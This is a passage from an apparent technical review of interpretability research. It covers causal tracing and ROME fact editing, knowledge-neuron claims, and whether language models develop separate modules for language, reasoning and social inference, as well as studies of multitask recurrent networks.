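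They then restored the stream at the subject while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, but restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such contrast. The MLP blocks in the middle layers therefore seem to turn a landmark's name into information about it. Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks recall a subject's properties, and that attention in later layers copies what is needed to the end of the prompt.

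The locations found by tracing are less consistent than the averages suggest. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on points of grammar, such as whether a verb should be singular, and could not distinguish an early site from a late one. Many individual facts didn't show the distinction either. The apparent location can also shift with the choice of noise, score and patch, so *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) treated the mid-layer account as a hypothesis to retest by other methods.

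### Rank-one editing

To test whether the middle layers store facts, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of an MLP block, *W*, as a memory that maps keys to values. These are different from the keys and values of attention heads. The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value is what the block adds to the residual stream. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

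1. Find the key *k\** by averaging the neuron activations for "Space Needle" over several texts that end with that name.
2. Search for a value *v\** that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the landmark doesn't turn into something else.
3. Change *W* so that *k\** now returns *v\**:

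$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix *C* records which keys are common in ordinary text, and including it reduces the disturbance to other memories. The change has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row of numbers, but it can alter every entry of *W*.

In a small example without *C*, the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), the old value is (1, 0) for "Seattle" and the new value is (0, 1) for "Paris". The edit adds (−1, 1) to the output for this key. It doesn't change the output for a landmark with the key (0, 1), because that key is orthogonal to the Space Needle's. But a landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with the Space Needle's key, so the edit adds (−0.6, 0.6) to its output and moves it towards "Paris" too.

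Meng and colleagues therefore checked each edit on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects whose answers should not have changed. They compared ROME with fine-tuning, which here means training one layer further on the new statement. The figures are for GPT-2 XL.

| | New answer beats old one | Same, with rephrased prompt | Similar subjects keep the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
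| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME changed the fact with little damage to neighbouring facts. Its edits generalised best when applied at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. This matched the tracing map, and Meng and colleagues took it as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

### Tracing does not predict where editing works

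That agreement was between two averages. Hase and colleagues asked whether it holds for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For many of them, the largest tracing effects lay outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, those facts should be harder to edit there than in other layers.

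They edited each fact at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise, and correlated this with the tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

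Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in editing success could be explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. Layer alone explained 94.7 per cent, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8. One reason the tracing effect added so little is that ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little other variation to explain. This cannot be the whole reason, because results were similar when they scored the edits on rephrased prompts or on neighbouring subjects, and when they used other editing methods.

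Hase and colleagues got much the same result when they tried erasing facts, strengthening them and restoring the answer the model gave under noise, although knowing where a fact is might matter more for erasing it than for inserting a falsehood. The tracing effect was most closely related to editing success in a task built to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite a noisy subject. Even there, it explained only about another 3 per cent of the variation.

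### How both results can be true

An edit can override a fact without changing the weights that store it. ROME is well suited to this because it chooses the new value by running the rest of the model and checking the answer. Suppose layers 14 to 18 together add 4 to the logit of "Seattle", and the edit is in layer 6. The search could find a value that adds 7 to the logit of "Paris", or one that makes the later layers retrieve facts about Paris instead. Either value would count as a perfect edit without showing that layer 6 had stored the original fact.

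Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing may correctly find the layer where a particular fact is stored, while an editor can write its replacement in a different one. Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but they point out that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so one would expect it to matter where information enters the residual stream.

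Tracing was still useful for choosing the token, because edits at the last token of the subject work better on average than edits at other tokens, although Hase and colleagues note that nobody had checked whether this holds for individual facts. Their result rules out the common practice of confirming a location by editing it. If an edit would have worked almost as well in a dozen other places, its success is very weak evidence for any one of them.

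### Knowledge neurons

A year before ROME, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had made a more specific claim, that a handful of neurons express a given fact. They studied BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". To score a neuron, they raised its activation in steps from zero to its normal value *w̄* and added up its influence on the probability *P* of the right answer:

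$$\mathrm{Attr}(w)=\bar w\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

The researchers kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model's MLP blocks. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts about different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being active had almost no effect.

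The causal effect is real, but the small number of neurons per fact comes partly from the method. Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average fell between two and five, so their average of about four does not show how many neurons a fact occupies. They also kept only the neurons that most wordings of a fact had in common, which assumes that the same neurons are used for a fact however someone asks about it.

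Niu and colleagues showed that the method isn't specific to facts. Applied to phrases like "these horses", it found one neuron in BERT for plural determiners ("these", "those") and another for singular ones. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, as expected, but also "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but tends to occur with plurals. They concluded that such neurons reflect which words occur together and do not store knowledge.

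Suppressing the neurons also rarely changed the answer, reversing at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent, depending on the model and the data. Meng and colleagues had similarly found that editing knowledge neurons in GPT-2 XL made the new answer more probable than the old one in only 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent without any edit. The right answer can remain much more probable than the alternatives after a 29 per cent fall in its probability, so these neurons contribute to recall but do not control it.

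### The neurons change with the wording

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the assumption about wording directly. They found the neurons for each wording of a fact separately, then calculated what share of them appeared for more than one wording. If three wordings give the sets {a, b, c}, {b, d} and {e, f}, only b appears more than once among the six neurons, so the score is 1/6, or about 0.17.

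In Llama 3 8B, 77 per cent of facts fell below the threshold for consistency with all three methods of finding neurons. The share was 55 per cent in Llama 2 7B and 42 per cent in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores are low in every case. Even the facts that counted as consistent in Llama 3 had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19, about the same as in the invented example.

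Low overlap could mean that the methods are noisy, so Chen and colleagues also erased neurons in Llama 3. For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found with one wording scored 0.34 for removing the answer to that wording but 0.04 for removing it from the others. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the second score to 0.40, but it also lowered the score for leaving unrelated facts alone from 0.90 to 0.50 and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 105 per cent. For consistent facts, the same procedure raised perplexity by only 18 per cent. Chen and colleagues infer that neurons are associated with a question rather than a fact, and that attention selects the neurons suited to the question.

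This is compatible with ROME's success on rephrased prompts because the two methods act at different tokens. Dai and colleagues looked at neurons at the blank, where the model has access to the whole question. ROME acts at the last token of the subject, and in a GPT model no token receives information from later ones. The activations at "Needle" are therefore identical in "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle stands in", and an edit there affects both. The model processes the name the same way across wordings, provided that the name doesn't change.

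### What an edit leaves unchanged

Edits should therefore fail when the subject's name changes or no longer comes first, and they often do. Niu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it recommended a lawyer for a toothache. When the prompt used "tooth pain" instead, the edited model still recommended a dentist. After an edit that changed its answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, the model completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". ROME succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time on the edited statements, but did much worse across larger sets of such questions.

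Niu and colleagues take this as further evidence that MLP weights hold patterns of words rather than knowledge. Meng and colleagues had already suggested a more modest reading, that the model may store "the Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle", so that changing both takes two edits. If so, the failures show that what a person would count as one fact has several entries in the model, but not that those entries contain no knowledge.

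Editing methods have even more trouble with the consequences of a changed fact. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer to where he studied should also change from Dublin to Boston. In a test by Yao and colleagues, described by Niu and colleagues, editing methods passed about 50 per cent of such questions, compared with 90 per cent for simple rephrasing. The edited model may fail because it still associates Humphrey directly with Dublin, or because it retrieves "Harvard" too late to look up its city.

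*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studied a model that consults the same memory at every step of a question. The memory is divided into sub-networks called experts, and each fact depended mainly on one of them. Suppressing that expert at every step cut recall to 0.169 on average, while suppressing other experts instead left it at 1.000. In every case tested, the model used the same expert when the fact was the second step of a two-step question. An edit to that expert should therefore carry over to the two-step question, and the paper concludes that such carry-over depends on an addressable memory. Ordinary language models do not have a memory built to work this way.

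Edits can also change too much. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model also produced false claims that fit the edit, such as that he invented the first vaccine. Human judges found text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models edited by constrained fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues edited one model repeatedly and found that the damage can grow with the number of edits.

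### Several routes to one fact

Tracing shows that an activation is enough to restore part of an answer, but the model may have other ways of reaching that answer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can recall a given fact about it. These sets were often small and skipped layers in between. But the same fact usually had more than one such set, of different sizes and in different parts of the model, and each was enough alone. This would help to explain why edits work in so many layers, though the experiment doesn't show that the model uses all these sets in a normal run.

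Having two routes to a fact also doesn't necessarily mean that one takes over when the other fails. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that depend on a date in the prompt. Information about the date can influence the answer through the tokens of the subject or by a direct route. When the researchers weakened the route through the subject, the direct route did not clearly strengthen in any of the four models they tested. The corrected changes were between −0.045 and 0.010, and none differed clearly from zero. Before correction, the direct route seemed to strengthen in all four models, but in a control the replacement activations caused the same rise by themselves. In indirect object identification, by contrast, backup heads do become more active after an ablation.

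### How localised facts are

Facts meet the three standards of localisation to different degrees, and each standard has a different budget.

| Notion | Smallest budget with a clear effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | About 4 of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons | More active in text that states the fact, but the set changes with the wording |
| Causal | The residual stream at one token and one layer of GPT-2 XL | Restores 8.7 of the 18.6 points lost to noise |
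| Editable | A rank-one change to one matrix | Rewrites the fact for most wordings that keep the subject's name |

The claim that these neurons represent facts has the weakest support. Their higher average activation does not show that the answer can be read from them on new examples, and no comparison here shows that other small sets of neurons would do worse.

Causal localisation holds in part. Recovering almost half of the lost probability from a single point is a large effect, but that point also carries everything that earlier layers have computed about the subject. The result is evidence about sufficiency, and because alternative routes exist, it is unlikely that any one layer is necessary.

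Editable localisation has the best evidence if a fact means a single statement about a named subject. It fails if the fact also includes its converse, synonyms and consequences. Nor does it identify a unique location, since ROME could change the answer to the exact prompt by editing nearly any layer of GPT-J. A successful edit therefore doesn't guarantee that the fact has been deleted, because the model may still give the old answer when the question is asked another way.

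## Language, reasoning and social inference: whether whole abilities use separate parts

Addition and recalling capital cities are narrow tasks. Brain damage can impair one broad ability and spare another. For example, some people lose most of their language but can still solve logic problems. A language model might be organised in a similar way, with one set of parts for all tasks that involve grammar and another for all those that involve other people's minds.

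### Localisers

Neuroscientists use a localiser to find the brain regions behind an ability. A localiser is a pair of conditions that ideally differ only in whether they require that ability. To locate language, neuroscientists scan people reading sentences and lists of made-up words, then select the regions that respond more to the sentences. This excludes the visual areas, which respond to both.

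Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used the method on language models to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states. In one of their stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer, and the model must say where Tom will look first. A control story is about a printed bus timetable that is out of date. Both stories contain outdated information, but only the first requires reasoning about a mind. The procedure has four steps:

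1. Run the model on all the stories and record each unit's activation at the last token before the answer. The units here are the coordinates of the residual stream after each layer.
2. For each unit, compare its average activation on target stories, *ā*<sub>T</sub>, with its average on control stories, *ā*<sub>C</sub>, relative to how much it varies within each kind (*s* is the standard deviation and *n* the number of stories):

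$$t=\frac{\bar a_T-\bar a_C}{\sqrt{s_T^2/n_T+s_C^2/n_C}}$$

3. Keep the units with a statistically significant difference, up to 1 per cent of the total.
4. Set them to zero and measure the loss of accuracy, then do the same with an equal number of the least selective units.

The first three steps only find units whose activity correlates with the ability, so the fourth has to show that the ability depends on them. Setting their activations to zero is a crude way to do this. AlKhamissi and colleagues had earlier damaged models' language by zeroing units that respond differently to sentences and made-up words. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Models depend on these units so heavily that even storing their values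 imprecisely can severely damage performance. If a localiser selects a few of them, zeroing them will harm language along with the model's other abilities.

The *t*-statistic gives some protection, because it stays the same when all of a unit's activations are multiplied by 20. But if such units are still selected, a control set of ordinary units won't reveal the problem.

### Four domains in six models

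Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Their 46 tasks cover four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain:

- language (8 tasks), such as making verbs agree and forming plurals of made-up words
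- formal reasoning (20 tasks), which includes arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program will print
- physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether an object will float or sink
- social reasoning (9 tasks), such as what someone feels or believes

Many of these exact tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner, so Han and colleagues call the assignment of tasks to brain networks a well-motivated hypothesis.

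Each task consists of paired prompts with different correct answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A neuron's score for a pair is

$$(z_{\text{original}}-z_{\text{alternative}})\times\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

where *z* is the neuron's activation and *L* is the logit difference between the right answer and the other one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and raising it by 1 would raise *L* by 0.2. Its score is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A neuron that distinguishes the two words equally well but has no influence on the verb scores zero. Han and colleagues added up the scores for each task and kept the top 0.1 per cent of the model's MLP neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 of them.

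Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9 per cent (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either), compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. If each set had 2,000 neurons, the pairs would share about 457 and 117 neurons respectively. Two random sets of 2,000 out of 2 million would share about two, so the domains are distinct but far from completely separate. Neurons for all four domains occur together in the middle and late layers, and only the language neurons are also common in early ones.

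To test whether one task's neurons matter for another, the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with misleading ones. For example, they could run the model on "Some customers know these" but give the neurons for subject–verb agreement the values they have on "Some customers know this". If the model then prefers "man" to "men" as the next word, subject–verb agreement shares neurons that matter with the task of matching a noun to "this" or "these". Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not.

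| Domain | Its neurons, its other tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

This is a clear double dissociation between language and the three kinds of reasoning. The evidence for a separate social domain is much weaker, because neither of its differences was statistically significant. The average of 25.9 also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs of tasks. Nine of the formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic, and several of those present the same sums in digits and in words. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19.

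Removing the neurons does much less damage than giving them misleading activations. In Qwen2.5-32B, misleading activations in one language task's neurons lowered performance on the other language tasks by 19.6 points, while removing the same neurons, by replacing their activations with the average, lowered it by 6.2. For physical reasoning, the loss fell from 14.9 points to 1.8. Removal still harmed the neurons' own domain more than the others. But if removing a part lowers performance by only two points, the ability doesn't depend on that part alone, and the model may have backups like those for indirect object identification.

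### Controls for wording

Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording, since physical problems mention objects and social ones mention people. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, using four measures of meaning or vocabulary, and compared the groups with the four domains. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the best of these groupings scored 0.39, while grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. Being in the same domain still predicted shared neurons after they controlled for prompt similarity, although the effect was smallest when they used the measure that best captures the meaning of whole sentences.

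All the scores in these comparisons come only from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The answers also differ by domain. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number, so some of the shared neurons may just make a number more likely as the output. A task in which the model judges whether a sum is correct would help to separate producing numbers from reasoning about them.

As another control, the researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the others. Its neurons separated language from the rest but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning. They conclude that the structure depends on the model being able to solve the tasks. This is plausible, but GPT-2 small is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ability from the effect of size.

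Han and colleagues suggest that brains and language models both became modular because learning one skill is less likely to damage another if the two use different neurons. Another theory is that specialised regions save a brain energy, because fewer cells need to be active at once. But training does not penalise a language model for having active neurons, so saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation. Han and colleagues' experiments compare trained models and do not test whether interference between skills causes modularity.

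### Grammar without a single grammar circuit

Hanna and colleagues asked a narrower version of the same question and got a less clear answer. They distinguished formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation). They looked for circuits for both kinds of task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The formal tasks included subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she", and the functional ones included indirect object identification and naming a country's capital. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that reproduced at least 85 per cent of the model's performance on the task.

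If models had a single language network, circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with circuits for functional tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Every circuit contained all the MLP blocks, and most of the connections shared by all the circuits were between these blocks. Excluding these shared connections only reduced the median overlap from 0.11 to 0.10.

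Hanna and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They scored its faithfulness from 0 (no better than running the whole model on an altered prompt) to 1 (as good as the full model). The median was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional, but only 0.01 and 0.05 when a circuit for one kind of task was tested on the other kind. When the researchers grouped tasks by these scores, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster.

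The two measures can disagree because overlap treats every connection as equally important. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11, however much those 20 contribute to performance. A circuit's performance on the other task does depend on how much they contribute. Even so, a circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another. In the journal version of the paper, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though not every task needs all of them. This organisation is looser than that of the human language network, which responds to both grammar and word meaning.

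### Theory of mind and pragmatics

Social reasoning, the weakest of Han and colleagues' domains, may itself combine several abilities. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether it shares units with pragmatics, the use of context to work out what a speaker means, as with irony. To understand a speaker, people often work out what the speaker believes and wants, an ability called theory of mind. Across 48 models, accuracy on theory of mind tasks had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on pragmatics tasks, and predicted it better than general language scores did.

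They then applied eight localisers to 20 models. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics, but only slightly more than zeroing the least selective units, which served as the control. Most of the loss therefore came from zeroing that many units, regardless of which ones. On the scale of their statistical model, the loss in theory of mind was 0.25, of which 0.06 was in excess of the control. For pragmatics, the loss was 0.30, of which 0.07 was in excess of the control.

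The experiments also did not show that the units are specific to social reasoning. Zeroing them had no clear effect on general language tests, but the harm to pragmatics was not clearly greater than the harm to those tests. For some localisers, zeroing the units also impaired the model's ability to track which object is in which box. A model needs a similar ability to follow Tom's keys, so part of what the localisers found may be a way of tracking objects rather than mental states. The localiser built from ironic and deceitful remarks, which one would expect to be the most relevant to pragmatics, did not produce a greater loss than its control. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive, which seems right.

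The abilities may have looked less separate than they are because the units tested were single coordinates of the residual stream, which are not natural units. Zeroing a coordinate after a given layer also removes everything earlier layers added to it. The same abilities might separate better along other directions, as syntax and word meaning do in some studies of subspaces.

### School subjects and languages

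A model can represent a distinction clearly without having different neurons for each side of it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, used three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to compare two ways of dividing text. One grouped questions by school subject into quantitative topics, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The other separated text into English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

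They measured a neuron's selectivity by its share of activity. If *M*<sub>d</sub> is its average absolute activation on domain *d*, its share for that domain is

$$\sigma_d=\frac{M_d}{\sum_{d'}M_{d'}}$$

With four domains, a neuron that averages 7 on Chinese and 1 on each of the other three has a share of 0.7 for Chinese. A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each domain.

A linear probe could identify the subject of a question from the model's activations more than 85 per cent of the time. But none of the 939,008 MLP neurons in the three models had a share above 0.6 for any subject. For languages and code, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons had a share above 0.6.

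Armstrong and colleagues then zeroed the 2 per cent of neurons with the largest shares for each domain and subtracted the harm caused by zeroing random neurons. Removing the neurons for one language raised the model's loss on that language by 1.8 to 3.4 on average and left the loss on other languages almost unchanged. The largest effect was in Mistral-7B, where removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 and the loss on English by only 0.013. A rise of 8.58 makes the correct next token about 5,000 times less probable, as a geometric average.

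Removing a school subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and on the other subjects by 3 to 8. In the clearest case the ratio was 2.4. This difference is tiny compared with the results for languages, but calling the pattern of damage flat, as the paper does, is too strong. Some of the damage to other subjects came from removing the elementary science neurons, which harmed every subject.

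The languages' sets of neurons had almost no overlap, but this is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because a neuron's shares must add up to one, so it can't have a very large share for two domains. The subjects' sets barely overlapped either, with a maximum overlap of 0.016.

The code neurons hardly matter for Spanish, but they do more than process code. Removing them lowered accuracy on English mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 percentage points relative to removing random neurons. The estimates are noisy, since there were only 150 problems and one model did better with random neurons removed than with none. Still, the effect was the largest in all three models, and it agrees with Han and colleagues' finding that arithmetic and code share neurons.

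Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese text mostly uses tokens that English text does not, so training on it mostly adjusts different neurons. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and sentence structure, so training on either subject adjusts many of the same neurons. They conclude that separate sets of neurons form "where and only where" the training data was already separate at the level of tokens.

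This explanation fits their results, but they did not vary the training data. It could be tested directly by training two copies of a model on the same biology and physics texts, using different tokens for the two subjects in one copy and the same tokens in the other. If the explanation is right, subject neurons should appear only in the copy trained with different tokens.

### Weight masks

Earlier studies looked for separate parts among the weights. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued that two functions can use the same neurons but different connections, so neurons are more like wires than components. Their method freezes a trained network and learns a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. Training rewards performance on one subtask and penalises every weight the mask keeps. The remaining weights form a candidate module. Inverting the mask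 deletes those weights instead, which shows whether other subtasks need them.

They used it to test two properties. The first is specialisation, which means using different weights for different functions. They trained small networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, using the same inputs and outputs for both. Addition and multiplication shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. After they removed all but the addition weights, one type of network added even when its input specified multiplication.

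The second is reuse, which means using the same weights whenever the network performs the same function. The networks had to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. They learned two adders, although one would have been enough. Deleting the weights for the first sum left accuracy on the second at 94 per cent in a simple feedforward network and at 100 per cent in a recurrent one. The location of the inputs and outputs evidently mattered more than the similarity of the operations. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sending two sets of inputs to one adder is hard to learn because the same weights have to both route the numbers and transform them.

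Lepori, Serre and Pavlick reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Break It Down* (2023). They also searched for subnetworks by deleting weights, in vision and language models trained on tasks that combine subtasks. They often found a subnetwork for one subtask that could be ablated while the model still performed the others.

The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because Csordás and colleagues also found separate subnetworks for different subtasks, which they called specialisation. Their negative result was about reuse, which requires two instances of one function. Ablation alone can make a failure of reuse look like successful modularity, since the two adders could be removed independently although they did the same job. Both studies share a weakness, because learning a mask is itself a kind of training and might assemble a working subnetwork that the intact model does not use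 as a unit. Inverting the mask only partly checks for this.

### Units, tasks and controls

Much of the disagreement about larger models comes from how many units each study counts. When Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, overlap was 5.4 times higher within domains than between them. At 5 per cent, it was 1.4 times higher. Some of this decline follows mathematically from comparing larger sets, but the ablations also became less specific. Hanna and colleagues' circuits had to reproduce 85 per cent of performance, so they included many minor connections. Their formal circuits overlapped with each other about 1.4 times as much as with functional ones (0.15 against 0.11). The two studies count different units, so the matching ratios are a coincidence, but both results suggest that the most influential units are fairly specific to an ability and depend on a larger set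 of shared units.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured overlap. When one domain includes nine versions of arithmetic, a high average overlap partly reflects arithmetic in particular. Hanna and colleagues used more varied tasks, and their highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to.

Neither point resolves the conflict over training data. Physical and social problems are both written in ordinary English, yet Han and colleagues found neurons whose disruption did about four times as much harm to physical reasoning as to other domains. That should not happen if separate neurons form only where the tokens differ. The results may conflict because Armstrong and colleagues selected neurons by activity. A neuron that is equally active on biology and history questions may still affect the answers to only one of them, and their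 measure would miss it. Their models were also much smaller, and a school subject is more a topic than a kind of reasoning. Scoring neurons in the same small models by their effect on answers to biology and history questions would show whether those models really lack subject-specific neurons.

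## Modules that single neurons do not show: multi-task networks and a decomposed language model

Armstrong and colleagues could read a question's school subject from a model's activations, but they found no neuron that strongly preferred one subject. The model may have no separate modules for different subjects, or it may have modules that a search through single neurons misses. Telling these possibilities apart requires studying units other than single neurons, and researchers have tried directions in activation space and pieces of the weight matrices.

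### One network, many tasks

The clearest experiments with directions use small recurrent networks. A recurrent network works in time steps, and its state *h*, the list of its units' activations, feeds back into the next step:

$$h_{\text{new}}=0.8\,h_{\text{old}}+0.2\,f(R\,h_{\text{old}}+S\,u+b)$$

Here *u* is the input, *f* is the nonlinear function, and training sets the matrices *R* and *S* and the constants *b*. With these proportions, each unit keeps 80 per cent of its previous activation at every step. The feedback lets the network retain information about a stimulus after the stimulus ends.

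In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained a single network of this kind on 20 tasks similar to those neuroscientists teach animals. In many of them, stimuli appear somewhere on a circle and the network must respond with a direction. In the Anti task, the correct response is the direction opposite the stimulus. In the DM1 task, the network receives two stimuli and must respond with the direction of the stronger one. A separate input, the rule, specifies which task to do.

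Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, repeated the experiment with 11 tasks and networks of 256 units. They compared how much each unit's activity varied across the trials of two tasks, A and B:

$$\text{FTV}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_A-\mathrm{Var}_B}{\mathrm{Var}_A+\mathrm{Var}_B}$$

A unit with a variance of 0.9 in Anti and 0.1 in DM1 scores 0.8. They counted a unit as specialised if its score was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning its variance was more than three times as high in one task as in the other. In networks that used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that never goes negative, 74 per cent of units were specialised. In networks that used tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, only 30 per cent were. Both types of network got more than 95 per cent of trials right on every task. According to Saha and colleagues, Yang's group had seen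 the same contrast and concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure.

### Dynamical motifs

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, studied how the state of such a network moves. While the input stays constant, the state tends to move towards fixed points, where it stops changing. In the MemoryPro task, the trained network receives a stimulus, waits, and then responds in the stimulus's direction. During the wait, the network has a ring of fixed points. The stimulus pushes the state to one place on the ring, where it stays, so its position records the direction. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring tilts into a plane where the output weights can turn the position into a response.

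Driscoll and colleagues call a recurring pattern like this a dynamical motif. The MemoryAnti task is the same except that the network must respond in the opposite direction. A network trained on both tasks used the same ring for both. The tasks diverged while the stimulus was present, when the rule input determined which fixed point the network's state moved towards. After that, the ring stored the response direction for both tasks.

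To check whether the tasks shared their fixed points, the researchers changed the rule input from one task to the other in small steps and tracked the points. One task's ring of fixed points changed smoothly into the other's. It is reasonable to infer that the two rings are one mechanism, although the intermediate inputs never occur in either task. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing.

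By contrast, Csordás and colleagues' networks learned a separate adder for each of two sums. But those sums had separate inputs and outputs, while the two memory tasks use the same ones. This difference may be enough to explain why only the memory tasks shared a mechanism.

A motif is a pattern in the state of the whole network, so it need not belong to particular units. When activations could only be positive, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and disabling a cluster caused selective deficits. Tanh networks might therefore perform the same separate functions without separate clusters.

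### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues tested this by looking for separable parts at three levels. Suppose one task depends on a quantity *a*, another depends on *b*, and two neurons carry both quantities.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | What separates *a* from *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | Sorting the neurons into groups |
| *a* + *b* | *a* − *b* | Rotating the axes by 45 degrees |
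| *a* + *b* | *b* | A linear map that need not preserve angles |

When one neuron holds *a* + *b* and the other holds *a* − *b*, silencing either neuron harms both tasks. But *a* adds the pattern (1, 1) and *b* adds (1, −1), which are at right angles, so a rotation can give each its own axis. In the last row, the patterns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart, and no rotation can change that angle. A linear map can still separate them by reading *b* from neuron 2 and *a* from the difference between the neurons. Subtracting neuron 2's activation from both neurons deletes *b* and leaves (*a*, 0).

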